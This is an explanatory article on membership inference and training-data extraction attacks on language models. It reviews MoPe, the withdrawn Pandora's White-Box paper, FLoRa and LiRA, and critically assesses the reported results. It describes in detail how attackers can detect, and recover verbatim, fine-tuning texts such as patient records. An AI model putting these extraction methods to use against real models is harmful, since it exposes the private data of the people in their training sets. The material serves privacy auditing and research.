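# Seth Neel's privacy attacks on language models: MoPe and Pandora's White-Box

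## How membership inference works and why auditors use it

Membership inference is the attempt to work out, using access to a trained model, whether a particular piece of data was in its training set. For a language model, that data is a text, such as a news article or a patient's record. Wu and Cao (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models*, trace the idea to genomics, where researchers showed that published summary statistics can reveal whether a specific genome is in the underlying database. Knowing only whether a record was included can do harm. If a clinic trains a model only on patients with one disease, anyone who learns that a patient's record was in the training set also learns the diagnosis.

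Seth Neel of Harvard Business School studied membership inference on language models with three Harvard students, Marvin Li, Jason Wang and Jeffrey Wang. Neel had been publishing since 2020 on machine unlearning, which means changing a trained model, without retraining it from scratch, so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. The four wrote *MoPe* (2023), which proposed an attack that adds noise to the model, and *Pandora's White-Box* (2024), which proposed a set of apparently far stronger attacks. They withdrew the second paper because of a software bug. They then built a cleaner test in *CheckMIABench* (2026), and MoPe and five other published attacks do no better than guessing on it by the main measure.

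### The membership game

Researchers define success at membership inference through a game. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, set it up roughly like this:

1. Draw a training set from some source of data and train a model on it.
2. Flip a fair coin.
3. On heads, pick an example from the training set (a member). On tails, draw a fresh example from the same source (a non-member).
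4. Give the attacker the example and access to the model. The attacker guesses how the coin fell.

The test depends on drawing members and non-members from the same distribution. Any given text is then equally likely to be either, so an attacker who is right more than half the time over many rounds must be getting information from the model, and the model must have kept some trace of its training texts. If the two groups differ in some other way, for example because the non-members are newer, an attacker can succeed without looking at the model. This kind of distribution shift causes many of the problems in the field.

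Yeom and colleagues measure an attacker by its advantage, which is twice its probability of guessing correctly, minus one. This equals the share of members it correctly flags minus the share of non-members it wrongly flags. An attacker that guesses at random has an advantage of 0, and one that is always right has an advantage of 1.

### The loss attack

A language model handles text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss of a text $x$ with $T$ tokens adds up how badly the model predicted each one:

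$$\mathrm{LOSS}(x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

A token that the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, while a token at 0.01 adds about 4.6. A low loss means the model predicted the text well.

Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, to lower the loss on the training texts. The simplest attack therefore picks a threshold and labels every text with a loss below it a member. This is the loss attack, which goes back to Yeom and colleagues. They also analyzed a closely related attack, which assumes the loss can never exceed some bound $B$ and answers "non-member" with probability equal to the loss divided by $B$. Its advantage is the average loss on fresh data minus the average loss on training data, all divided by $B$. That difference is the usual measure of overfitting, so the attack's advantage is proportional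 to how much the model overfits.

Large language models are harder to attack with membership inference because they overfit very little. Developers typically train them on huge collections of text, often in a single pass. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) reports that GPT-2's training loss was only about 10% below its loss on unseen text, even though OpenAI trained it on the same data for about twelve passes.

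A second problem, which would remain even if the gap were larger, is that a single threshold does not separate how predictable a text is from whether the model trained on it. A standard software license gets a low loss whether or not that copy was in the training set, and a page of serial numbers gets a high loss even if it was.

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, show how poorly the loss attack can perform. They trained an image classifier on half of a standard dataset and ran the attack on all of it. The attack was right 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where membership should have been most likely. Among the 1% with the highest loss, it was always right. So the attack could rule out membership for some images but could not establish it for any. On a small GPT-2 model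 that they trained on half of a collection of Wikipedia text, its accuracy was 50.0%.

### Reference models and their price

An auditor can account for how hard a text is to predict by comparing the target model's loss on it with that of a reference model, a second model that never trained on the text. If the target predicts the text much better than the reference does, the most likely explanation is that the target trained on it. One way to compare the losses is to divide one by the other, as *Pandora's White-Box* does for models with a known earlier version.

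The strongest attacks use many reference models. In the Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA), developed by Carlini and colleagues, the attacker trains models on random subsets of the data, chosen so that each example is in the training set of half of them. This gives two groups of scores for an example, one from models trained on it and one from models that were not. The attacker fits a bell curve to each group, runs the target model on the example, and checks which curve makes the target's score more probable. This in effect gives each example its own threshold, so a text that is easy to predict counts as a member only if the target model predicts it even better than expected.

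Each attack used 64 to 256 reference models. That is practical for a small image classifier that takes six minutes to train, but mostly impractical for a language model. Dodd, Shilov and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* that each reference model should have the same design and training as the target, so training it takes about as much computing as training the target did. Some variants use only one or two reference models, but training even one extra copy of a large model still takes a great deal of computing.

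Li and colleagues assumed an attacker who can neither train more language models nor obtain a suitable reference model. That assumption explains most of what is unusual about MoPe's design. It also means that a weak result from such an attack could show either that the model leaks little or that the attack is too weak without a reference model.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tried to settle which it is by training over 4,000 GPT-2-style models of up to a billion parameters (weights) and running LiRA on them. LiRA did better than guessing, so the models do leak some information about their training data, but how much better depends on the metric.

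### Scoring an attack

An attack gives each text a score and flags it as a member if the score passes a threshold. The most common summary of an attack's performance is the AUC, the area under the curve that plots correct flags against false ones as the threshold moves. It equals the chance that the attack scores a random member above a random non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Hayes and colleagues got AUCs below 0.7 in every realistic training setting, with 0.699 for their most exposed model and 0.553 for the largest.

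The AUC averages over all thresholds, including ones that nobody would use because the attack wrongly flags most non-members. Carlini and colleagues use two imaginary attacks to show how an average can mislead. One is always right about a known 0.1% of users and guesses at random for everyone else. The other is right 50.05% of the time for every user. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first reliably exposes anyone. The researchers recommend fixing a low false positive rate (the share of non-members wrongly flagged) and reporting the true positive rate (the share of members correctly flagged) at that level.

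*Precise Detection and Extraction of Training Data from LLMs*, from Neel's research group, SAFR AI Lab, gives a true positive rate of 20% at a false positive rate of 1% as an example of a serious risk. An attack with those rates, run on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, would flag 200 of the members and 10 of the non-members. About 95% of its 210 flags would be correct, even though it would miss 800 of the members.

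Those odds depend on the even split. Suppose instead that only 1% of the candidates are members, so 100,000 texts include 1,000 members and 99,000 non-members. The same attack on the same model now flags 200 members and 990 non-members, and only about 17% of its flags are right. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports this effect with LiRA itself. When the share of members was realistic, the precision of LiRA's flags on well-trained models fell from near-perfect to much lower. This is a large problem for someone searching the web for texts that a model might have trained on, but less of one for an auditor comparing two prepared lists of equal length.

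### Levels of access

What an attacker can compute depends on what the model's owner hands over. The authors of *Pandora's White-Box* distinguish three levels:

| Access | What the attacker gets |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Generated text, and the loss on any text the attacker submits |
| Gray-box | Also the logits, the raw scores the model gives to every possible next token |
| White-box | The weights themselves, or the gradients, which show how the loss would shift if each weight changed slightly |

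The loss attack needs only black-box access, but MoPe needs white-box access because it alters the model's weights. An outside critic of a commercial model will usually have black-box access at best, while the developer, or a court with the power to order disclosure, could have full access. These labels are not standard. Wu and Cao use "gray-box" for an attacker who knows part of the training data, which is a different advantage from having access to the model.

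### From membership to extraction

In the membership game the attacker already has the text, whereas training data extraction starts without it. The attacker tries to get the model to produce training text word for word and to pick that text out from the model's other output. The standard method is to generate many candidates and then rank them with a membership inference attack.

Easy texts also cause trouble in the ranking. Neel and Chang (2023), in *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models*, report that an early version of the method put common phrases and trivial numbers at the top of the list. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues did much better on GPT-2 by favoring texts that scored as likely under GPT-2 but not under a second measure, such as another language model. They checked 1,800 candidates from 18 variants of the attack, and over 600 were verbatim training text, including one person's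 name, address and phone number. In the best variant, 67% of the candidates were training text.

*Pandora's White-Box* uses a targeted form of extraction. The attacker knows how a text begins, feeds that opening to the model, generates several continuations and keeps the one that ranks highest. False positives matter far more than misses in this ranking, because a miss loses the attacker only that text, while a list full of false hits is worthless.

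### What an audit can establish

Neel and the students also proposed using membership inference to settle copyright disputes over training data and to check whether test questions had leaked into a training set. Its main use in auditing is to measure how much of its training data a model has retained. Carlini and colleagues call it by far the most common technique for privacy audits. Auditors use it because it works on a finished model, while the more sensitive methods require planting special records before training starts.

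Auditors can use membership inference to check whether unlearning has worked, for example after a developer tries to remove personal information, toxic material or outdated text from a model. The auditor takes the texts that the developer says are gone, together with a matched set that was never in the training data, and runs a membership inference attack on the altered model. If the unlearning worked, both sets are effectively non-members and no attack can tell them apart. An attack that separates them more accurately than chance would explain is therefore evidence that the model retains some trace of the removed texts.

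A successful attack is evidence that a model leaks information about its training data, but a failed one shows only that this attack found nothing. In the Wikipedia experiment, the loss attack scored 50.0% and LiRA scored 65.6%, so an auditor who had only the loss attack would have reported no leak. In 2023, Li and colleagues made a similar criticism of papers that treated an unremarkable loss as evidence that a model had forgotten a text. Their criticism is sound, even if one doubts the attack they proposed instead.

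Evidence that a model doesn't leak membership has to come from how the developer trained it. Differential privacy is a family of training methods that put a mathematical limit, set by a number $\epsilon$, on how much any single record can affect the model. Yeom and colleagues proved that no membership attack on such a model can have an advantage above $e^{\epsilon} - 1$. At $\epsilon = 0.1$ that is about 0.105, so even the best attacker guesses right at most about 55% of the time. These methods reduce accuracy and lengthen training, which is why most audits use attacks instead.

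A text can leave a detectable trace in a model without being memorized. In the GPT-2 study, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues count a string as extractable if some prompt makes it the model's most likely continuation, which is roughly what people mean by verbatim memorization. Hayes and colleagues found that texts that are easy to detect can still be very hard to extract. They took the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked as the most likely members for a model with 140 million parameters, of which 713 were members. They then gave the model the first 50 tokens of each and measured how likely it was to produce the next 50. Even for the member most likely to be reproduced, the chance was about one in 100,000 per attempt. An attacker would need some 230,000 tries to have a 90% chance of seeing that text once, so an audit that tested only for recitation would have missed all 713 members.

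## MoPe, 2023: detecting training text by adding noise to the model

MoPe (Model Perturbations) is a membership inference attack that measures how much the loss on a text rises when the attacker adds random noise to the model's weights. Li and colleagues presented it in December 2023 at EMNLP, a conference on language processing. They wanted it to catch training texts whose loss looks ordinary.

The loss on one text is like a landscape in which each setting of the model's weights is a position and the loss there is the height. Training moves the weights downhill on the training texts, so the researchers expected the weights to end up near the bottom of a fairly steep valley for a text in the training set, where a step in almost any direction raises the loss. For a text the model never saw, the weights are more likely to sit on a slope, where some steps raise the loss, others lower it, and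 the changes roughly cancel. A difficult training text can have an average loss even when the weights are at the bottom of a steep valley.

This is expected but not proven. Training minimizes the average loss over the whole collection, about 100 million sequences in these experiments, so the weights need not be at a minimum of the loss for any particular sequence.

### The algorithm

To score a text, the attacker does the following:

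1. Draw a random number for every weight in the model from a bell curve (a Gaussian) with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$.
2. Add each number to its weight, which gives a slightly damaged copy of the model.
3. Compute the loss on the text under the damaged copy and subtract the loss under the original model.
4. Repeat with fresh noise, up to 20 times in all, and average the differences.
5. Label the text a member if the average is above a threshold.

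The attacker can reuse the noisy copies for every text but must run each text through all of them. With 20 copies, scoring a text takes 21 passes through a model, while the loss attack takes one.

### What the score measures

The score has a mathematical meaning. Write $\theta$ for the weights, $\epsilon$ for the noise and $\ell(x, \theta)$ for the loss on text $x$. For small noise, a Taylor expansion approximates the new loss as

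$$\ell(x, \theta + \epsilon) \approx \ell(x, \theta) + g^{\top}\epsilon + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\epsilon^{\top} H \epsilon$$

Here $g$ is the gradient and $H$ is the Hessian, a table of the loss's second derivatives with one row and one column per weight. Each diagonal entry measures how sharply the loss curves along a single weight, and the trace, $\mathrm{Tr}(H)$, is the sum of these entries.

Averaging over the noise removes the linear term, because each random number is as likely to be negative as positive. In the quadratic term, the products of noise on two different weights also average to zero, while the squared noise on a single weight averages to $\sigma^2$. Only the diagonal survives:

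$$\mathrm{MoPe}(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(x, \theta + \epsilon) - \ell(x, \theta)\right] \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}(H)$$

This way of measuring a trace with random noise is called the Hutchinson estimator, and it means the attacker doesn't have to write out the Hessian. That table would have about five quadrillion entries even for the smallest model in the experiments, which has 70 million weights.

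As an invented example, suppose $\sigma = 0.005$, so that $\sigma^2/2$ is 0.0000125. Suppose also that a training text and a fresh text have the same loss, but the trace is 20,000 for the training text and 8,000 for the fresh one. The noise then raises the loss by about 0.25 on the training text and 0.10 on the fresh one. A MoPe threshold between those two values separates the texts, which the loss attack cannot do because their original losses are equal.

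The noise has to be small enough for the approximation to hold but large enough to raise the loss measurably. The number of draws also matters, because the linear term vanishes only on average and can change the loss in a single draw by more than the curvature does. If single draws in the invented example had a standard deviation of 0.4, the average of 20 draws would typically be off by about 0.09. With 10 draws, the error would be about 0.13, nearly the whole gap between the two texts.

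### The Pythia experiments

Li and colleagues tested MoPe on Pythia, a family of open language models from the research group EleutherAI. EleutherAI trained all the Pythia models on the same texts in the same order, using the Pile, a public collection drawn from 22 mainly academic sources. Li and colleagues used eight models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, each saved after one full pass over a version of the Pile without near-duplicates. They scored 1,000 random sequences from the training data and 1,000 from the Pile's test set, using 20 noisy copies of each model up to 2.8 billion parameters and 10 of each of the two larger ones.

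For the six smaller models, they tried four values of $\sigma$ between 0.001 and 0.05 and kept the one with the highest AUC. This was usually 0.005, which they then used for the two largest models without a search. The choice can affect the AUC considerably. On the 1-billion-parameter model, the AUC in the search was 0.514 at $\sigma = 0.005$ and 0.592 at 0.01. Tuning $\sigma$ this way also requires a set of texts that the attacker already knows were or were not in the training data. The paper's AUCs for the 410-million-parameter model don't quite match, with a best value of 0.596 in the search but 0.650 in the main results.

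Li and colleagues compared MoPe with the loss attack and with an adapted version of DetectGPT, which Mitchell and colleagues had designed to recognize machine-written text. DetectGPT changes the text instead of the model. A small second model rewrites part of the text (here 15% of the tokens, in two-word stretches), and the attacker measures how much worse the target model predicts the altered versions. A workshop version of the paper describes this kind of attack as measuring curvature with respect to the model's input, and MoPe as measuring it with respect to the weights. To save computation, Li and colleagues used 10 rewrites per text instead of the original method's 100, so the comparison may understate DetectGPT's performance.

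| Parameters | Loss attack, AUC | DetectGPT, AUC | MoPe, AUC | MoPe, members caught at 25% false positives | MoPe, members caught at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.507 | 0.521 | 0.612 | 30.6% | 4.9% |
| 160M | 0.512 | 0.515 | 0.646 | 37.6% | 4.9% |
| 410M | 0.513 | 0.525 | 0.650 | 41.1% | 7.2% |
| 1B | 0.516 | 0.532 | 0.567 | 26.1% | 4.6% |
| 1.4B | 0.517 | 0.534 | 0.571 | 25.9% | 4.7% |
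| 2.8B | 0.504 | 0.510 | 0.565 | 28.0% | 4.0% |
| 6.9B | 0.523 | 0.506 | 0.522 | 25.2% | 2.0% |
| 12B | 0.525 | 0.504 | 0.516 | 25.7% | 2.4% |

MoPe had the highest AUC on the six smaller models, with a large lead on the three smallest. With 1,000 training texts and 1,000 other texts, the standard error of an AUC near 0.5 is about 0.013, so luck in the choice of texts cannot explain a value of 0.650. At 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, the loss attack is level with MoPe or slightly ahead, and the differences are within sampling error. The abstract nevertheless presents MoPe as more effective than loss-based attacks across the range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters.

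In the same abstract, Li and colleagues describe MoPe as a way to identify training texts "with high confidence", but the results at a 5% false positive rate do not support that. Flagging texts at random at that rate would catch 5% of members, and MoPe beat that on only one of eight models. Even on that model, it would flag 72 of 1,000 members and 50 of 1,000 non-members, so only about 59% of its flags would be right. On the 6.9-billion-parameter model, it caught 2.0% of members, while the loss attack caught 2.6%. At a 25% false positive rate, MoPe beat guessing on every model, though only barely on the largest two, and a threshold that flags a quarter of non-members gives little confidence that any particular flagged text was in the training data.

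At a 25% false positive rate, the loss attack caught only 16% to 19% of members, while guessing would catch 25%. Since training lowers the loss on members, the attack should do at least as well as guessing if the training and test texts are otherwise alike. A shortfall this large suggests that the test texts were easier to predict than the training texts, for reasons unrelated to training. In 2026 the same four researchers, Wang and colleagues, reran MoPe on matched texts and got AUCs between 0.487 and 0.504 on models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, which overturned the 2023 detection results.

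### Model size, a combined attack and training order

MoPe's AUC fell as the models grew, while the loss attack's rose slightly. This was odd, because *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) had found that larger models memorize more. Li and colleagues doubted that the larger Pythia models were more private. They suspected that the estimate of the trace gets noisier as the number of weights grows. Using half as many draws on the two largest models would also have made the estimate noisier, but the drop had already begun at 1 billion parameters, where they still used 20.

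The researchers also combined MoPe with the loss attack by putting both scores on a common scale and applying a threshold to their weighted sum. This made little difference on the smaller models. On the two largest, where each attack alone had an AUC of about 0.52, the combination reached 0.55 at 6.9 billion parameters and 0.544 at 12 billion. An AUC of 0.55 is still weak, and the researchers chose the weighting that gave the highest AUC, which tends to overstate performance unless the weighting is then tested on new texts.

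Another experiment tested whether the trace a text leaves on a model fades as training continues. The researchers took 2,000 texts from each of ten points in the training order and computed their average loss and average MoPe score at the end of the first pass. Loss was lower for texts the model had seen recently, but the MoPe score showed no such trend. They considered this consistent with Biderman and colleagues' finding that a text's position in Pythia's training did not affect whether the model memorized it. But a score that carried no information about training would also show no trend, so this result is weak evidence that MoPe detects a lasting trace.

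### Does the score track curvature?

The Hessian of a language model is too large to check directly, so Li and colleagues trained a tiny network, with layers of 20 and 10 nodes, to recognize handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. For this network they could compute the exact trace for each image. The trace had a correlation of 0.42 with the MoPe score, so the score accounts for about 18% of the variation in the trace. This only weakly supports the abstract's statement that MoPe accurately approximates the trace in practice. As an attack on the same network, MoPe with 40 draws had an AUC of 0.635, compared with 0.783 for the loss attack. The network was 94% accurate on its training images and 84% accurate on new ones, and such overfitting helps the loss attack.

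Later work supports part of the intuition. Earlier studies had found that the loss curves sharply around individual examples that a model has memorized. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) shows that averaging the curvature over many examples reverses this pattern. The steep directions differ from one memorized example to the next and largely cancel out, while directions that many examples share remain steep. Removing the flatter components from three layers of OLMo-2, an open 7-billion-parameter model, cut its word-for-word recitation of memorized training passages from 99.9% to 3.4%, but also made it worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts.

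This fits MoPe's picture of a steep valley, at least for passages that a model can recite. For MoPe to work, the same must be true of ordinary training texts, most of which affect the model much less. The finding also suggests why the signal would be hard to detect. If the loss on a memorized text rises steeply in only a few directions specific to that text, then adding noise to every weight mixes those directions with a vast number of unrelated ones.

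Flatter models are also not necessarily more private. Kim, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Membership Privacy Risks of Sharpness Aware Minimization*, trained classifiers with a method that looks for weights around which the loss stays flat. These models leaked more than ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of images, the AUC of the LiRA attack rose from 0.730 to 0.764, even though the flatter model was more accurate on new images. This does not refute MoPe, which compares texts within a single model, but it shows that the link between sharpness and membership is less simple than the valley picture implies.

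### What an average loss proves

Li and colleagues also concluded that a text with an average loss may still be detectable as training text, which matters more to auditors than the attack itself. One of the methods they criticized was a 2022 unlearning method by Jang and colleagues, which adjusts the model's weights to raise the loss on the text it should forget. One of the method's tests for success is whether that loss has come close to the loss expected on a text the model never saw.

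That test should instead compare the text's loss with the loss it would have had if the model had never trained on it, which can be far from the average. Suppose unseen texts have an average loss of 3.0 per token, but an unusual medical record would have had a loss of 4.0 if the model had never seen it. Training lowers the record's loss to 2.0, and unlearning raises it to 3.0. The record now passes the test, although the model still predicts it much better than it would have without training on it. This argument does not depend on MoPe, so the collapse of the 2023 results does not affect it.

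The criticism applies less well to the other paper they criticize, *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*. They list it in their introduction among the works that rely on loss, but later acknowledge that it defines memorization by extraction.

Li and colleagues' data also do not fully support their argument. They reasoned that some training texts must have an ordinary loss and an unusually high MoPe score, because MoPe outperformed the loss attack. They illustrated this with a plot for the 12-billion-parameter model, but at that size MoPe barely beat guessing, so a high score is weak evidence of membership. The abstract also says that loss alone cannot determine "extractability" and that MoPe can recover training texts with average loss. But the experiments tested only whether MoPe could distinguish training texts from other texts, and the researchers left extraction to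 future work.

Theory offers better support for looking beyond the loss. An earlier proof that an attacker needs only the loss relied on the assumption that the probability of training producing a given set of weights depends only on the training loss. In *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024) show that this assumption fails for stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of training on small random batches. Under their own assumptions, the best possible test also uses the gradient on the text and the Hessian of the training loss, both of which require access to the weights. In one of their experiments, an attack based on this result reached an AUC of 0.791 without any reference models, compared with 0.767 for LiRA.

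This result supports white-box attacks in general more than it supports MoPe. MoPe estimates the trace of the text's own Hessian, which the formula does not use. The formula also assumes that training has settled near a minimum, which may not hold for a language model after a single pass over its data. Suri and colleagues tested their attack only in simple settings, because computing with the Hessian takes too much computation in most others.

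*Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models* (Duan, Khona and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence that a model can retain a text it seems to have forgotten. The researchers looked at complex texts that the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model had seen only once. The model could not recite some of these texts at one checkpoint but recited them almost perfectly at a later one, without having seen them again in between. The researchers went back to the earlier checkpoint, added a small amount of Gaussian noise to every weight, and kept the best of 200 attempts. The noisy copies reproduced these texts about as well as the later checkpoint did. The same procedure failed on texts that the model had not memorized, and drawing 200 samples from the model without added noise also failed.

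These hidden texts had much lower losses than texts the model had not memorized, and Duan and colleagues propose using the loss as a simple way to find them. Here the loss revealed texts that a recitation test would have missed, but Li and colleagues had warned that the loss would miss some texts too.

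## Pandora's White-Box, 2024: supervised attacks, extraction and withdrawal

In *Pandora's White-Box*, Wang and colleagues reported much stronger attacks than MoPe on pretrained and fine-tuned language models. They posted the paper on arXiv in February 2024 and withdrew it on July 15, with the comment "Found software bug in experiments, withdrawing in order to address and update results." They did not specify which experiments the bug affected, and a year later arXiv still had no corrected version. The results below come from the June 2024 version, the last before the withdrawal, and any of them could be wrong.

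### A classifier trained on gradients

The strongest attack on pretrained models requires white-box access and labeled examples. The attacker uses 10,000 texts from the model's training data and 10,000 texts from outside it to train a classifier that tells the two groups apart. Wang and colleagues call this a supervised attack.

The classifier works from the gradient of the loss on each text. The gradient has one entry per weight, far too many for a classifier, so the researchers summarized each layer's entries with three norms: the sum of their absolute values, the square root of the sum of their squares, and the largest absolute value. They did the same for the gradient with respect to the input embedding, the list of numbers that represents the text inside the model. This reduced each text to about 450 numbers for the smallest Pythia model and 1,170 for the one with 6.9 billion parameters.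 They then trained either a logistic regression, which multiplies each number by a learned factor and adds up the results, or a small neural network.

The reasoning behind the attack is loose. MoPe assumes that the model's loss on a training text is at a local minimum, where the gradient with respect to the weights should be small. But when the researchers tried each norm alone, without a classifier, only the largest entry of the input gradient worked, with an AUC of 0.667 on the 1-billion-parameter model. Training does not minimize that gradient, which measures how sensitive the loss is to changes in the text.

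Pandora's White-Box tested the classifiers on another 2,000 texts from the Pile's training set and 2,000 from its validation set. The table also includes a gray-box version of the logistic regression.

| Parameters | Logistic regression, AUC | Neural network, AUC | Neural network, members caught at 0.5% false positives | Gray-box, AUC | Gray-box, members caught at 0.5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
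| 70M | 0.682 | 0.660 | 7.1% | 0.674 | 1.2% |
| 160M | 0.679 | 0.632 | 4.7% | 0.684 | 1.0% |
| 410M | 0.681 | 0.624 | 4.6% | 0.675 | 1.1% |
| 1B | 0.786 | 0.777 | 22.0% | 0.694 | 1.2% |
| 1.4B | 0.787 | 0.738 | 16.1% | 0.685 | 1.5% |
| 2.8B | 0.562 | 0.537 | 0.8% | 0.664 | 2.2% |
| 6.9B | 0.783 | 0.738 | 14.4% | 0.690 | 1.6% |

On the 1-billion-parameter model, the neural network caught 440 of 2,000 members while wrongly flagging 10 of 2,000 non-members, so about 98% of its flags were right. The abstract describes the new attacks as "hundreds of times better" than earlier ones, but this depends on very weak baselines. At the same false positive rate, guessing would catch 10 members, the loss attack caught 5 and MoPe caught 1. The neural network caught 440 times as many members as MoPe and 44 times as many as guessing would.

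Wang and colleagues also considered 1,000 labeled texts of each kind enough for a strong attack. That is roughly true of the neural network's AUC, which was 0.734 with 1,000 texts and 0.777 with 10,000. But at a 0.5% false positive rate, the network caught only 5.8% of members with the smaller set, compared with 22% with the larger one.

Pandora's White-Box does not explain the drop at 2.8 billion parameters, which is suspicious. The gray-box attack did better on that model than the white-box attacks, although it uses only information that a white-box attacker also has. With only the input-gradient norms as input, the logistic regression had an AUC of 0.449 on the same model, and the 95% confidence interval excluded 0.5. A classifier trained on correctly labeled texts would not normally do worse than guessing on new texts from the same two groups. This could be a sign of an error in the data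 or the code, though it does not identify the error.

A supervised attack also learns any difference between its two groups of examples, including differences that existed before training. The MoPe experiments had already produced signs of such a difference in the Pile.

### The gray-box variant

Many companies keep their models' weights secret, so Wang and colleagues adapted the attack to use only logits. The last layer of a language model converts the model's internal summary of the text so far into a logit for each possible next token. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and others showed that an attacker who collects the logits for enough prompts can reconstruct this layer, apart from an unknown change of coordinates. Wang and colleagues used the reconstructed layer to compute the gradient for that layer alone, then trained a classifier on the gradient. They simulated the reconstruction on Pythia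 and did not attack a commercial model.

The logistic regression had an AUC between 0.66 and 0.69 at every model size. SAFR AI Lab described this attack as comparable to the white-box attacks at low false positive rates, but on the 1-billion-parameter model it identified 1.2% of members, while the white-box neural network identified 22%.

### The loss ratio on fine-tuned models

Companies often take an open pretrained model and fine-tune it on their own data. This gives the attacker a free reference model, because anyone can download the original (the base model), which never saw the private data. The attack that Wang and colleagues call FLoRa, for fine-tuned loss ratio, divides the loss on a text under the fine-tuned model by the loss under the base model:

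$$\mathrm{FLoRa}(x) = \frac{\ell(x, \theta_{\text{fine-tuned}})}{\ell(x, \theta_{\text{base}})}$$

A low ratio suggests that the text was in the fine-tuning data. Suppose the base model has a loss of 2.0 per token on a standard cover letter and 4.0 on an unusual medical note. A hospital fine-tunes the model on data that includes the note but not the letter, and the losses fall to 1.9 for the letter and 3.0 for the note. The loss attack picks the letter as the more likely member because its loss is lower. FLoRa correctly picks the note because its ratio is 0.75, compared with 0.95 for the letter.

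The researchers fine-tuned Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and two versions of Meta's Llama-7B on 1,000 texts from the Pile's validation set for one epoch (a full pass over the data). FLoRa's AUC ranged from 0.947 to 0.987, and it identified 93% to 98% of members at a 1% false positive rate. On the same Pythia models, the loss attack's AUC ranged from 0.613 to 0.777. The paper's main text gives the number of fine-tuning texts as 1,000, but the appendix with the detailed results gives it as 500.

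### Extracting the fine-tuning data

Wang and colleagues then tried to recover fine-tuning texts word for word. They fine-tuned five models on 1,000 Pile texts for up to four epochs and attacked 500 of the texts. For each text, they gave the model the first 50 tokens, generated 20 continuations and kept the one with the lowest loss ratio. The attack succeeded if that continuation matched the next 50 tokens exactly.

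| Model | After 1 epoch | After 2 epochs | After 3 epochs | After 4 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0% | 1.6% | 53.6% | 79.8% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0% | 1.6% | 47.2% | 87.4% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.8% | 7.8% | 59.2% | 89.8% |
| Llama-7B | 0.6% | 9.8% | 60.2% | 90.2% |
| Llama-7B-chat | 0.4% | 14.4% | 62.2% | 89.2% |

After one epoch of fine-tuning Pythia-2.8B, FLoRa could identify almost every fine-tuning text, but the extraction attack recovered fewer than one in a hundred. Extraction worked much better after two more epochs.

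The ranking step worked well. After three epochs, 64.6% of the correct continuations for Pythia-2.8B had more than a 5% chance of appearing on a single try. A continuation with at least a 5% chance appears at least once in 20 tries at least about 64% of the time. The attack recovered 59.2% of the correct continuations, close to the share that the model was likely to generate at all, so FLoRa must usually have picked the right continuation when the model generated it.

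The abstract describes these results as extracting "over 50%" of the fine-tuning dataset, which overstates them. The texts averaged 441 tokens. The attacker already had 50 tokens of each text and recovered another 50 from 59.2% of them, or about 7% of the dataset's tokens. An attacker might be able to get the rest by feeding each recovered passage back into the model, but the researchers did not test this.

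The results also have an odd ceiling after four epochs, when each of the five models gave between 91.4% and 92.4% of the correct continuations more than a 0.1% chance of appearing. A limit that varies so little across such different models probably comes from the data or the code. It could be harmless, for example if some texts were too short, but the paper's withdrawal makes it harder to dismiss.

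A 50-token opening is a lot for an attacker to know. In the researchers' more realistic example, a hospital fine-tunes a model on records that begin with the patient's name, and the attacker knows only the name. They therefore studied openings of 2, 4 and 8 tokens. They lacked the computing power to generate continuations, so they calculated how likely the model was to produce the correct one. Given a 2-token opening, Pythia-1B had more than a 10% chance of producing the next 50 tokens for 0.8% of the texts after two epochs and 43% after three. These calculations suggest that a short opening can be enough once the model has memorized a text, but the researchers ran no complete attack, and they used Pile texts, not medical records.

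### Why good detection gave poor ranking on pretrained models

Pretrained models were so unlikely to reproduce a particular passage that the researchers did not try to extract any. They tested only the ranking step, in which the attack had to pick out the true continuation of a training text from a set that also included 20 continuations Pythia-1.4B had generated from the same opening. Random guessing would succeed 4.8% of the time. The supervised logistic regression succeeded 15.2% of the time and the neural network 22.1%.

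Wang and colleagues' explanation is that the classifiers had learned a different task. They had learned to separate training texts from other human-written texts, while the ranking step requires separating training texts from the model's own output. A model tends to find its own output easy to predict, so such text can resemble training data. When the researchers retrained the classifiers on training texts and generated continuations, the success rates rose to 90.1% and 88.3%. (The abstract gives about 95%.)

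This improvement is less useful than it looks because the retrained classifiers may have learned only to recognize human writing, which requires no information about the model's training data. To rule that out, the researchers would have needed to run the same test on texts the model had never seen. If the classifiers had picked out the true continuations of those texts just as often, their success would have been unrelated to membership in the training data.

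### Independent evidence on fine-tuned models

In the fine-tuning experiments, members and non-members came from the same pool of Pile texts, which avoids the mismatch that undermines the pretraining results. A software bug could still have affected these experiments. For example, if the code had shown the model each text more often than intended, both the detection and extraction rates would have been too high. Tests by other researchers are therefore better evidence.

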